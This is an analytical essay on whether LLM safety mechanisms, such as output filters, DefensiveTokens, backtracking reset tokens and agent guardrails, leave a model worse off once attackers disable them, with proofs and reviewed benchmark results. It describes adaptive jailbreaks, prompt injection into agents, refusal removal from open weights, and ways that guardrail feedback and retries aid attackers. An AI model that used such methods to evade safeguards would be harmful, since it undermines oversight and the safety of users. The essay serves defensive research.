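# Whether adding a safety mechanism can leave a model worse off once attackers switch it off

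## What switching off a safety mechanism means, and what counts as worse

Developers of AI chatbots add safety mechanisms to stop their systems from helping with harmful requests. A mechanism can stop protecting the model because a customer leaves it off, a hostile user finds an input that gets past it, or somebody with a copy of the model edits it out. Developers often assume that the model is then exactly as safe as it was before they added the mechanism. This is true by construction for some mechanisms, but for others developers are guessing how a trained system behaves in a state they never intended, and they can be wrong.

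According to Google's documentation page *Safety settings*, a developer building a chatbot with Gemini can switch on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters, and can choose how strict each one is. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are all off until the developer sets them. A few built-in protections, such as those against content that endangers children, always stay on. A developer who turns the hate-speech filter on and later turns it off expects the chatbot to behave as it did before. That expectation seems safe here, because the filter acts on the text going in and out and doesn't change the model.

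The broader strategy of layering safeguards depends on the same expectation. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring to prevent harm "even if one layer fails". This argument works only if the remaining layers are as strong after the failure as they would have been if the failed layer had never been added.

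### Models, refusals and filters

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training, determine what it writes. After a first round of training on large amounts of text, developers usually train the model again on examples or ratings of good answers. The part of this second round that concerns harm is called safety training. Its most familiar result is the refusal, a reply that declines to help. A filter is a separate program that checks the request or the reply and blocks whatever it flags.

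Researchers commonly measure safety with two rates. The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge, often another language model, labels unsafe, with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the outcome that the defence exists to prevent. Both depend on how they are measured. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, note that an unsafe rate depends on the judge, the prompts and the settings under which the model runs. In one of their tests, switching on the step-by-step reasoning mode of a small Qwen3 model, without changing its weights, raised the unsafe rate of its final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. Anyone comparing a model before and after it loses a safeguard has to keep the judge, prompts and settings the same, because otherwise a nine-point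 difference may have nothing to do with the safeguard.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, which makes it much more likely to succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) fitted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, recorded an average success rate of about 92% for adaptive attacks on defences for AI agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Because adaptive attacks succeed this often, what remains after a defence fails matters in practice.

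### Kinds of mechanism, and ways of losing them

The simplest kind of safety mechanism is a filter around the model. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. An older model then answers instead. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has the safeguards lifted in some areas. A separable layer is a mechanism like this, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and which an operator can remove entirely.

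Another kind is an added prompt or token. Mistral used to offer a setting, documented in its *Safe Prompt*, that put four sentences of instructions about care, respect and truth before the user's messages. (The company now recommends configurable guardrails instead.) A prompt added only after training is also a separable layer, because the weights were not trained with it. The separation is less clear when the developer trains the model with the prompt present or trains it to produce a special token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a reset marker after starting an unsafe reply. The serving software then discards the text so far and shows the user only the new reply that follows. An operator can suppress the marker with one setting, but the tendency to produce it stays in the weights, along with whatever else the model learned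 during that training.

The remaining kind is behaviour that developers train into the weights, such as ordinary refusals. It has no outside part that attackers could remove, so there is no obvious earlier state to return the model to.

Any of these can be missing simply because nobody applies it. Gemini's optional filters are off by default. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes the company's current input filters, where a developer can disable a category by setting its threshold to the maximum. The developer can also choose whether requests go through when the moderation service fails. If they do, an outage switches the filter off without anyone deciding to. Latif and colleagues train with a safety prompt and test without it, reasoning that users of open models cannot be relied on to include one.

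A particular input can also suppress a mechanism that still works for everybody else. The input may look harmless to a filter, or it may make a reset marker very unlikely to appear. The third possibility is to remove the mechanism from the model itself, which requires access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues report that people have modified numerous such models specifically to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. Russinovich (2026) observes in *Fool's Gold* that versions without refusals appear within days of the release of essentially every popular open-weight model. He adds that an attacker who holds the weights can discard any protective component that lies outside them.

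### The fallback gap and monotonicity

Three versions of a model need names. The baseline model is the model as it would be without the safety mechanism, ideally trained on the same data. The defended model has the mechanism present and working. The switched-off state is the defended model after someone has skipped, suppressed or removed the mechanism. Write h_0, h_on and h_off for their harm rates, using either the unsafe rate or the attack success rate so long as it is the same one throughout. The fallback gap is then

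h_off − h_0,

with both rates measured under the same attack. A positive gap means that the switched-off model is worse than one that never had the mechanism. Zero is what the usual assumption predicts.

The defended model should be compared with the original under the same attack, because an attack that strips refusals makes an undefended model more dangerous too. Comparing it with an untouched original would wrongly attribute to the defence damage that the attack does to any model. Russinovich avoids this by measuring four conditions: the original model, the original under attack, the defended model, and the defended model under an attack worked out again for that model. The fallback gap compares the two attacked conditions.

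His results also show that a switched-off model can be less useful to an attacker than its baseline. He trained models to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests once an attacker removes their refusals. Seven of the eight models met his criteria. After the attack, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. Attackers who draw many answers and compare them can recover some correct content, and for certain models a good deal of it. Still, these switched-off models clearly behave differently from their baselines, and if training can make the switched-off state safer, it could presumably also make it more dangerous.

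Monotonicity is a stricter notion. It is the property that adding a defence never raises the harm an attacker can cause, and testing it means comparing the best attack on each system. Let H_0 be the harm rate under the best attack on the baseline. Let H_D be the harm rate under the best attack on the defended model, where the attacker may do anything within reach, including switching the defence off and attacking what is left. Monotonicity holds when

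H_D ≤ H_0.

An attacker can choose to switch the mechanism off, so H_D is at least the harm rate under the best attack on the switched-off state. If that rate exceeds H_0, monotonicity fails. A positive fallback gap under a weak attack does not prove that it fails, because a stronger attack might bring both models to the same harm rate. Monotonicity can also fail when the gap is zero, because a defence can make successful attacks easier to find while it is still running.

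It also follows that breaking a defence does not show that it is harmful. Nasr and colleagues got past prompt-based defences at rates above 95%, and found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with those defences and without them. The defences added almost nothing, but this gives no reason to think that the models would have been better off without them.

### When a defence stops paying

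Monotonicity concerns the worst case. A developer deciding whether to ship a defence may care more about the average, and there a defence with a bad switched-off state can still be worth having if attackers seldom reach that state. Suppose they disable the mechanism with probability q. Expected harm is then

q·h_off + (1 − q)·h_on.

The defence pays as long as this stays below h_0, the harm rate without it. Rearranging, h_on + q·(h_off − h_on) must be less than h_0, so the defence stops paying when

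q > (h_0 − h_on) / (h_off − h_on),

provided h_off is above h_0. If h_off is equal to h_0 or lower, and the defence does some good while it is on, the right-hand side is at least 1 and no probability is high enough to make the defence a bad bargain.

Suppose the baseline model produces harm 5% of the time, the defended model 1%, and the defended model with its mechanism switched off 9%. The break-even point is (5 − 1) / (9 − 1) = 0.5, so the mechanism reduces expected harm only if attackers disable it less than half the time. If they disable it 10% of the time, expected harm is 1.8%, well below the baseline. If they disable it 80% of the time, expected harm is 7.4%, which is worse than having no mechanism.

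The weak point in this calculation is q, which depends on who is attacking and how hard they try. It also changes over time, since a method for disabling a popular safeguard spreads once somebody publishes it. The people who disable safeguards are also unlikely to be a random sample of users. If their requests are the most dangerous ones, a plain count of disabled sessions understates the harm, and q should carry more weight than that count suggests. For a determined attacker who has the weights of an open model, q may be close to 1, in which case the result depends almost entirely on h_off.

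### Worse than with the defence on, or worse than without it

Switching off a useful safety mechanism makes the model less safe than it was with the mechanism working, so h_off is above h_on. This shows little more than that the mechanism had an effect. Finding out whether h_off is also above the baseline, h_0, requires measuring h_0.

The backtracking experiment shows how much the two findings can differ. With the reset marker available, the defended Llama model gave unsafe responses to 1.5% of harmful prompts. When Zhang and colleagues applied a strong penalty to the marker, that rate doubled to about 3%. This was still lower than the 5.2% for a baseline model trained on the same data without backtracking. Without that baseline, the doubling could be misread as a sign that the training had left the model dependent on a mechanism that is easy to disable. The fallback gap is about minus two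 points, and the break-even formula gives a value above 1, so on these figures the defence is a net benefit however often someone suppresses the marker. The prompts were ordinary harmful requests, not adversarial ones, and the comparison could come out differently under attack.

Whether a model counts as worse off can depend on the baseline. Latif and colleagues started with VibeThinker-3B, a small model that its developers had trained heavily for reasoning, and gave it further safety training with a safety prompt present. They then tested the resulting models without the prompt on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each. One version, trained with a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, had an unsafe rate of 15.2%. That is not detectably different from VibeThinker-3B's own rate of 15.4%, but it is 4.7 points worse than the 10.5% rate of Qwen2.5-3B, the earlier model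 from which VibeThinker-3B descends.

Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions. Most of those 4.7 points were there before the safety prompt was added, so they are not evidence against the prompt, though they matter to someone choosing which of the two models to install. Isolating the effect of training with a removable prompt would require a third baseline, produced by the same training run without the prompt. This is why the definition of the baseline model requires the same data.

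### Three routes to a worse outcome

A safety mechanism can also leave a model worse off by changing what the rest of the model learns, which is the least visible route. If the mechanism is present during training, the rest of the model may learn differently because of it, and removing it then leaves a model that never existed before. Russinovich illustrated this in a small experiment with a harmless marker phrase. He trained one set of models in the ordinary way to produce the phrase on certain prompts, and trained a matched set to do the same under a simulated refusal-removing attack. The ordinarily trained models produced the phrase in 78.31% of responses before a real attack and 0.14% after it. The matched set produced it in 0.55% of responses before the attack and 99.98% after. Both sets had learned the phrase but almost never produced it in the state they were not trained in. Safe behaviour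 that a model learns only with its safeguard in place might disappear in the same way when the safeguard is removed.

A defence can also make a model easier to attack while it is still switched on. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) compared nine defences for image classifiers, each of which does extra computation on every image, with the underlying models alone. Four of the defences weakened a model that was already robust. One had a published accuracy of 52.65% on images altered by an attacker. Under a more careful attack, its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 49.3% for the underlying model alone.

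Finally, a safeguard can make things worse by giving attackers a new target, which they may want to abuse rather than bypass. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that deliberately trigger a safeguard's false alarms so that it blocks legitimate users' requests. These attacks produce no unsafe text, so measuring the unsafe rate would not detect them. The harm is that the service stops working for legitimate users because of a weakness that the safeguard introduced.

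## Layers that can be removed without changing the model

The usual assumption holds most clearly for a filter that can only replace a reply with a refusal. Removing such a filter restores exactly the original model, by construction. A short proof shows that adding the filter can't make the best attack on the model more harmful, but the proof's premises are easy to break in a real product.

### The proof

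M(x, r) is the baseline model's reply to an input x, where r stands for the random choices the model makes while writing. The filter checks the request, the reply or both. D(x, r) is what the user gets, which is a fixed refusal s if the filter flags something and M(x, r) unchanged otherwise.

Suppose D(x, r) is harmful. The refusal s is harmless, so D(x, r) must be M(x, r), which means that the baseline gives the same harmful reply to the same input. The defended model's harmful outputs are therefore a subset of the baseline's, and no input is more likely to produce harm with the filter than without it. That includes the attacker's best input against the defended model, so

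H_D ≤ H_0,

which is monotonicity.

The proof doesn't depend on the filter's accuracy, so it holds even for a filter that blocks only harmless replies and protects nobody. Accuracy matters for stronger guarantees. For example, Feng and Stiller (2026) prove in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* that a filter leaks nothing on any prompt if it replaces every leaking reply with a known safe one. For this to work, the filter must recognise every leak, and attackers must be unable to tamper with it.

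If an operator removes the filter, every reply is M(x, r), so the switched-off system is the same as the baseline. The fallback gap is therefore zero under every attack, including ones not yet invented.

A similar argument works for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, for example to send email or delete files. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, study a filter that permits only certain actions in each situation. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability with which any agent, however malicious, could reach an unsafe state within k steps of situation s. Then

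V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible s′. Forbidding an action takes one option out of the maximum, which can lower the maximum or leave it alone but never raise it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, reaches the same conclusion from another direction: a blocked action has no external effect, so it can't be the step that turns a safe record of actions into a violation.

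Baheri and Wei's result depends on the assumptions that the agent can always halt and that halting is safe. Ray's argument does not account for the delay a block causes, the block's visibility, its effect on memory or any retries that follow.

### How the premises fail

If the harm rate counts only unsafe text, refusals are harmless by definition, but they may not be if it also counts what happens to the user. For example, if a household robot has lit a stove and the filter blocks the command to turn it off, the block causes the hazard. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached several guardrails, or external safety checks, to the same simulated household agent. They point out that guardrails which check each action as it comes up intervene only after the agent has carried out part of its plan. One of these, RoboSafe, cut the share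 of attacks that ended in a physical hazard from 47.74% to 5.75%, the best result in the comparison, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions.

Coding agents show a milder version of the same problem. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers sorted 300 runs of a guarded coding agent by the guardrail's effect and found 55 in which the agent failed to finish harmless work it could have done. They also had a category for runs in which the guardrail introduced abnormal behaviour that the unguarded agent had not shown. That category would always be empty if a guardrail only blocked actions and its refusals were harmless.

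A refusal can also give the attacker information. Suppose that only one of 1,024 possible prompts draws a harmful reply from the baseline, and that all the failures look alike. An attacker with 20 tries finds the prompt about 2% of the time. Now add a filter that misses this prompt but refuses the others, and suppose each refusal message lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates. The attacker then needs at most 11 tries. The best prompt is as harmful as before, so H_D equals H_0 and monotonicity holds, but the defended model is much easier to attack with a limited number of tries. The proof covers the maximum that a search can reach, not the number of tries needed to reach it.

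*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of leak helps attackers in practice. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, but an attacker has added an instruction to the notice to redirect the money. A guardrail blocks the payment. If it explains that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one. If it gives no reason, the attacker learns only that the payment failed, but the agent gives up and the user's rent is never updated.

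Across a large set of such scenarios, with an attacker who read every message, attacks on an agent built on Qwen3-Next-80B succeeded 95.0% of the time with no guardrail, 30.3% with a silent one and 39.3% with one that explained itself. The explanations therefore raised attack success by nine points, though the guardrail was still far better than none. Some of that increase may not come from the attacker reading the explanations, since they also raised attack success slightly (from 1.2% to 2.7%) on a benchmark whose fixed attacks ignore the messages. Under attack, the silent guardrail also reduced the share of users' legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 73.8% to 58.6%. Man and colleagues recovered most of that loss by training the guardrail against an attacker who reads its messages. The guardrail learned to refer to what the user had asked for, which gives an attacker no condition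 to fake. After this training, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time and the agent completed 68.4% of legitimate tasks.

Retries matter because the proof compares a single attempt with the guardrail to a single attempt without it. Many guardrails for agents let the agent try again after a blocked action. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can revise and retry up to a limit set by the developer, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. In one of Baheri and Wei's experiments, the agent has to halt on its fourth refusal in a row. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on an unguarded agent that gets one try. A guardrail halves this to 2.5%, but the software sends every failed try back, up to four tries in all. If the tries are independent, the attack now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6%, nearly twice the original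 rate. A developer who added the guardrail and the retry loop together has therefore made the product more dangerous, although the increase comes from the retries. With four tries and no guardrail, the attack would succeed 18.5% of the time.

The proof compares a model with and without a filter, and its last premise is that the developer changes nothing else. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* for keeping safety layers outside the model, partly so that engineers can verify and update them independently. They also suggest coordinating how cautious each layer is, to make the whole system less conservative. This is sensible engineering, but if developers loosen one layer because another covers the same risk, the layers are no longer independent.

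A hypothetical model gives harmful replies 5% of the time. Its developer adds a filter that catches 90% of them, then relaxes the model's safety training because users complain about refusals, which raises the unfiltered rate to 12%. The filter reduces the rate to 1.2%, but switching it off brings the rate back to 12%, seven percentage points higher than if the developer had never built the filter. Removing the filter doesn't change the model underneath, but that model is already less safe than the original. Of the four premises, this is probably the hardest to check from outside, because the developer may have relaxed the training without recording any connection to the filter.

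### DefensiveTokens

Some layers change the model's input and can still be removed completely. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed one in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other data that the model processes for an honest user.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. Chen and colleagues add five new tokens to the vocabulary and give them random embeddings. They then take about 51,000 ordinary instructions, leave half as they are, and plant injected instructions in the data of the rest. The target answer y is always the one that the undefended model gave to the clean version. Training adjusts the new embeddings t to reduce

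L = −log p(y | [t; x]),

where [t; x] is the input x with the five tokens in front. The loss is low when the model gives its normal answer despite the injection. Gradient descent changes only t, about 20,000 numbers in all, and every weight of the model stays frozen.

Developers can add protection by putting the five trained tokens before each input. If they leave the tokens out, the model runs exactly as it did before the tokens were trained. Ordinary text can't replace these tokens, whose embeddings are about a hundred times larger than those of normal words.

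Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the largest benchmark, with more than 31,000 hand-designed injections, the tokens cut the average attack success rate from about 27% to 0.24%. Defences that retrain the model's weights had rates between 0.20% and 0.51%. A much stronger attack uses the model's gradients and full knowledge of the tokens to optimise the injected text. It succeeded 95.2% of the time without the tokens and 48.8% with them. Full retraining with the same loss and data reduced this to about 29%, so the removable defence was less effective than retraining against the strongest attacker. The tokens also don't protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

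The subset proof doesn't apply to DefensiveTokens. They change the model's input, so the model may write something it would never have written otherwise, and in principle some of it could be worse. In these tests the tokens lowered attack success on every model and benchmark. A simpler defence in the same comparison did not. It adds one sentence to the prompt telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, and is just as easy to remove. On a benchmark of agents that call tools, this reminder raised attack success on all four models, from 29.6% to 42.2% in the worst case. Its fallback gap is zero, and on that benchmark the models were safer without it. (Defences that alter images before a classifier sees them can have the same problem.)

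Being able to remove a layer without changing the model also doesn't show how easily an attacker can get past that layer while it is on. Wang and colleagues' guardrails can all be added to an agent and removed without changing it, yet the share of unsafe episodes in which they failed to intervene at all ranged from 7% to 82%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of nine defence configurations tested against an attacker that kept adapting, only a filter in the application's own code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

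### Vetoes and advice

A veto decides whether an output takes effect, while advice goes back into the model and influences what it produces next. The subset proof covers only vetoes, because a warning changes the model's input and may lead it to take an action it would not have taken otherwise. Even a plain refusal becomes advice if it stays in the conversation where the model can read it.

Current guardrails for agents often both block actions and give the agent feedback. TRIAD, the system in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), can let an action proceed, return feedback so that the agent revises its plan, or make the agent refuse. The harness in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) returns every refusal to the model as an error message, and the model plans again. It guarantees that even a hijacked agent can take only the actions that the rules allow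 at that moment, although the agent may leak data through permitted actions. This guarantee limits what the worst possible agent can do, but it doesn't rule out that a particular, fairly well-behaved model will do more harm with the feedback than without it. Ray adds that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, records of the unguarded agent may not be enough to predict how the guarded one will behave.

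In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails that use a language model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. They compared three settings. In the first, the agent gets no predictions. In the second, it can ask for a prediction and is free to ignore it. In the third, the constrained setting, the guardrail checks each eligible action, blocks those it predicts to be unsafe, and returns feedback so that the agent can try again. Four models served as the agent in two environments, one for digital office work and one for simulated household tasks.

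The table's office-work figures are safety adherence scores from 0 to 100, which fall when the agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or information. The household figures are the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and the benchmark could confirm that it did so safely.

| Model | Office: no prediction | Office: advice | Office: constrained | Household: no prediction | Household: advice | Household: constrained |
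|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 22.98 | 24.22 | 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 20.38 | 20.00 | 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 28.29 | 28.86 | 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 27.50 | 22.00 | 26.00 |

In the office environment, advice alone lowered adherence by 3.41 points for Qwen3.5-27B and raised it by 2.61 for GPT-5.6-Terra, while constraints raised it for all four models. In the household environment, constraints helped Gemini a great deal, but confirmed safe success fell for the other three, by about seven points for GLM. GLM's overall task success fell by only 4.45 points, so failed tasks alone don't account for its drop in confirmed safe success.

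GPT-5.6-Terra's failure measure in the household environment rose from 6.08% to 12.66% under constraints. This measure counts attempted actions that failed to execute, for example because the agent had skipped a necessary earlier step. The increase suggests that the agent became clumsier, but doesn't show that it did twice as much harm.

The smaller differences also need caution. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the prediction tool in the household advice setting, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower than with no predictions available. Either having the tool available changed its behaviour, or scores vary by that much from run to run. If scores do vary that much, the changes of two or three points in the office advice setting may also be noise.

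A further experiment with Qwen3.5-27B on office work suggests that most of the benefit came from the blocking. Zhao and colleagues kept the guardrail's risk judgements but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. Adherence rose by another 3.46 points, while task completion fell by 10.49. When they reversed the judgements, so that the guardrail blocked what it had judged safe and allowed what it had judged risky, adherence reached 90.1, the highest of these results, but task completion was only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, which is a reason to distrust any safety score reported without task completion.

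Zhao and colleagues never disabled a guardrail, so these results describe only working ones. Their guardrails don't change the agent's weights, so starting a new task without one returns the agent to the setting with no predictions. Switching a guardrail off halfway through a task would be different, because its earlier warnings and reassurances would stay in the agent's context and could still influence it. In one recorded office task, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish, and did so without checking further.

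## What happens when a model trained to retract unsafe text can no longer do so

Backtracking changes a model's weights by training it to retract an unsafe reply and start again. If someone then blocks the retraction, the resulting model differs from both the original and the one its developers intended, and they can only learn how safe it is by measuring it. When developers remove an outside filter, they know exactly what is left because the filter never changed the model's weights.

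Zhang and colleagues introduced backtracking in September 2024 and came close to making that measurement. Their result is early and covers two small models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, but it is useful because they also trained baseline models on the same data without backtracking. They started from versions with no safety training so that earlier training by the models' makers wouldn't affect the comparison.

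### The reset token and the two stages of training

The reset token is an extra vocabulary entry that the model can produce at any point in a reply. The serving software deletes the text before the token from the reply, but that text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Each safety example has a prompt x, a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻. Zhang and colleagues cut y⁻ off at random points until a safety classifier judged the remaining opening unsafe. Call that opening u, and write R for the reset token. For each example, training reduces

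L = −log p(R y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x).

The first term trains the model to reset and reply safely after it has written the opening u, and the second trains it to reply safely from the start. Because u appears only as text already given, neither term makes the model more likely to write it. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to avoid making unsafe replies more likely.

This stage had little effect on its own. Afterwards, Llama reset on 0.2% of safety prompts and Gemma on 2.4%.

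The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and trains the model to favour the better one. For a preferred reply a and a rejected reply b, the standard loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)) − log(p(b | x) / p₀(b | x))]),

where p₀ is the model before this stage, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference. The loss falls as a becomes more likely relative to b.

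In pairs that encourage resets, the preferred reply begins with an unsafe opening, resets and continues safely, while the rejected reply is unsafe throughout. In pairs that discourage bad resets, the preferred reply is safe throughout, while the rejected reply begins safely, resets and then turns unsafe.

After DPO, Llama reset on 49.9% of safety prompts and Gemma on 60.6%, but the models almost never reset on prompts unrelated to safety. Llama's unsafe rate was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for its matched baseline, and Gemma's was 6.1%, compared with 10.8%.

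### Whether the model learned to start badly

The pairs that encourage resets look worrying, because the preferred reply contains unsafe text. A model might learn from them that a bad start is fine as long as a reset follows, and it would then be dangerous without the reset. The algebra is more reassuring. If v is the rest of the unsafe reply after u, then

log p(u R y⁺ | x) = log p(u | x) + log p(R y⁺ | x, u)

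log p(u v | x) = log p(u | x) + log p(v | x, u).

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between these two quantities, compared with the same difference for p₀. The term log p(u | x) is in both, so it cancels. The pairs therefore train the model on what to do after a bad start, but they don't directly change how often it starts badly. Training could still change that frequency indirectly, since all these probabilities come from the same weights.

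The cancellation also removes a benefit of ordinary preference training, which compares y⁺ with y⁻ from the first word and so makes unsafe openings less likely relative to safe ones. The two replies in a backtracking pair always share an opening, so training on them doesn't have this effect. The supervised stage still teaches safe replies from the start, but the backtracking model gets less training than the baseline in avoiding a bad opening. If the model were worse than the baseline with backtracking switched off, this would be a plausible reason.

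The high reset rates do not by themselves show that this happened, because some resets followed openings that were already safe. If every reset had followed an unsafe opening, Llama would have started unsafely on half of the safety prompts, while its baseline gave unsafe replies to only one in twenty. In one published example, the model politely declined to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and declined again at greater length. In another, it had written only "Sure," before resetting. Zhang and colleagues considered adding training pairs to discourage resets from one safe reply to another, but left them out for simplicity, so the training did little to prevent needless resets.

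The reset rate therefore can't show whether openings got worse. Testing this would mean running a safety classifier on the deleted text and on equally long openings from the baseline, and Zhang and colleagues published no such comparison. The deleted text also matters because software outside the model does the deleting. Somebody who runs the model with software that doesn't recognise the reset token will see the opening that should have been deleted as well as the safe reply, even though the model has done everything it was trained to do.

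### Making the token less likely

The experiment that came closest to switching resets off was about speed. Because resets discard text, on the safety prompts they delayed the first visible word by about a second and cut useful output per second by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried making resets rarer by subtracting 5, 10, 15 or 20 from the reset token's score, which determines how likely the model is to choose it. Subtracting 5 recovered most of the lost speed and left safety at a similar level. Subtracting 20 doubled Llama's unsafe rate to about 3%.

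The test set had 1,033 prompts, so these rates correspond to about 15 unsafe replies with the token fully available, 31 with it suppressed and 54 for the matched baseline. The fallback gap is about 3.0 − 5.2 = −2.2 percentage points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples, its standard error is

√[(0.030 × 0.970 + 0.052 × 0.948) / 1,033] ≈ 0.0087,

or 0.87 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval from −3.9 to −0.5 points. On these prompts, the model with its resets suppressed was probably still safer than one that never learned to backtrack.

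The interval is rough. A paired analysis would probably narrow it, because both models answered the same prompts, but it would require the result for each prompt. A larger problem is that the 3% comes from a statement that the model became twice as unsafe. If the true multiple were 2.4, the suppressed rate would be 3.6% and the interval would include zero.

Llama's improvement to 1.5% should be measured from 5.2%, the figure in the results table for the baseline with both training stages. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues give the starting figure as 6.1%, which is the result for Gemma with backtracking. In the main text they use 5.3%, which comes from a Llama baseline that had only the supervised stage. The discrepancy remains in the version published at ICLR in 2025.

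Llama reset on roughly 515 of the 1,033 prompts, yet suppressing the reset token added only about 16 unsafe replies. If the suppression stopped most of the resets, only about 3% of them had been preventing an unsafe reply. In the other cases, the opening was harmless or the model recovered in ordinary words. Llama therefore probably had not come to rely on the reset for half of its replies.

That argument depends on how many resets the suppression stopped. Subtracting 20 from a token's score divides its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, but doesn't ban it. The test used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so a reset could still appear if its original score was more than 20 above every alternative. Safety declined consistently as the penalty grew, which suggests that some resets still occurred at the milder settings and perhaps at the strongest one too. A complete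 ban might therefore raise the unsafe rate above 3%.

Greedy decoding may also make the suppressed model look safer than it would be in ordinary use. Chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random, and when Zhang and colleagues drew one random reply per prompt, the Llama baseline's unsafe rate rose from 5.2% to 14.4%, while the backtracking model's rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. With ten random replies per prompt, 66% of prompts drew at least one unsafe reply from the baseline, compared with 16% from the backtracking model. Resets probably caught many of the extra unsafe openings that random choice produced, and a model that couldn't reset would lose that protection. Nobody measured the suppressed model with random sampling, and Zhang and colleagues ran the suppression test only on Llama, although Gemma reset more often.

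### What the attack tests can show about the switched-off state

Zhang and colleagues also tested four attacks with the token available: prefilling, which supplies the beginning of the model's reply; AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks from earlier work; and an adaptive attack designed for backtracking. They never combined an attack with suppression, but their results put an upper limit on how often the combination could have succeeded. Blocking the token can change the outcome only where a reset would have appeared, so with the same attack inputs, the success rate after blocking can be no higher than the original success rate plus the reset rate. The last column of the table gives this limit, capped at 100%.

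| Model | Attack | Baseline success | Backtracking success | Reset rate | Highest possible success with token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Llama | AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Llama | GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama | Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemma | Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% | 100% |
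| Gemma | AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemma | GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% | 85.0% |
| Gemma | Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% | 62.0% |

Under the adaptive attack, even the worst case is better than the baseline, by 15.5 points for Llama and 20 for Gemma. Under the other attacks, the worst case is worse than the baseline, so a model with the mechanism switched off could be better or worse. Prefilling is the least informative attack because the models reset almost every time, but it is also the one where losing the reset token could matter most.

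The limit applies only to inputs that Zhang and colleagues prepared against a model with a working reset. An attacker who had blocked the token could prepare new inputs, which might succeed more often.

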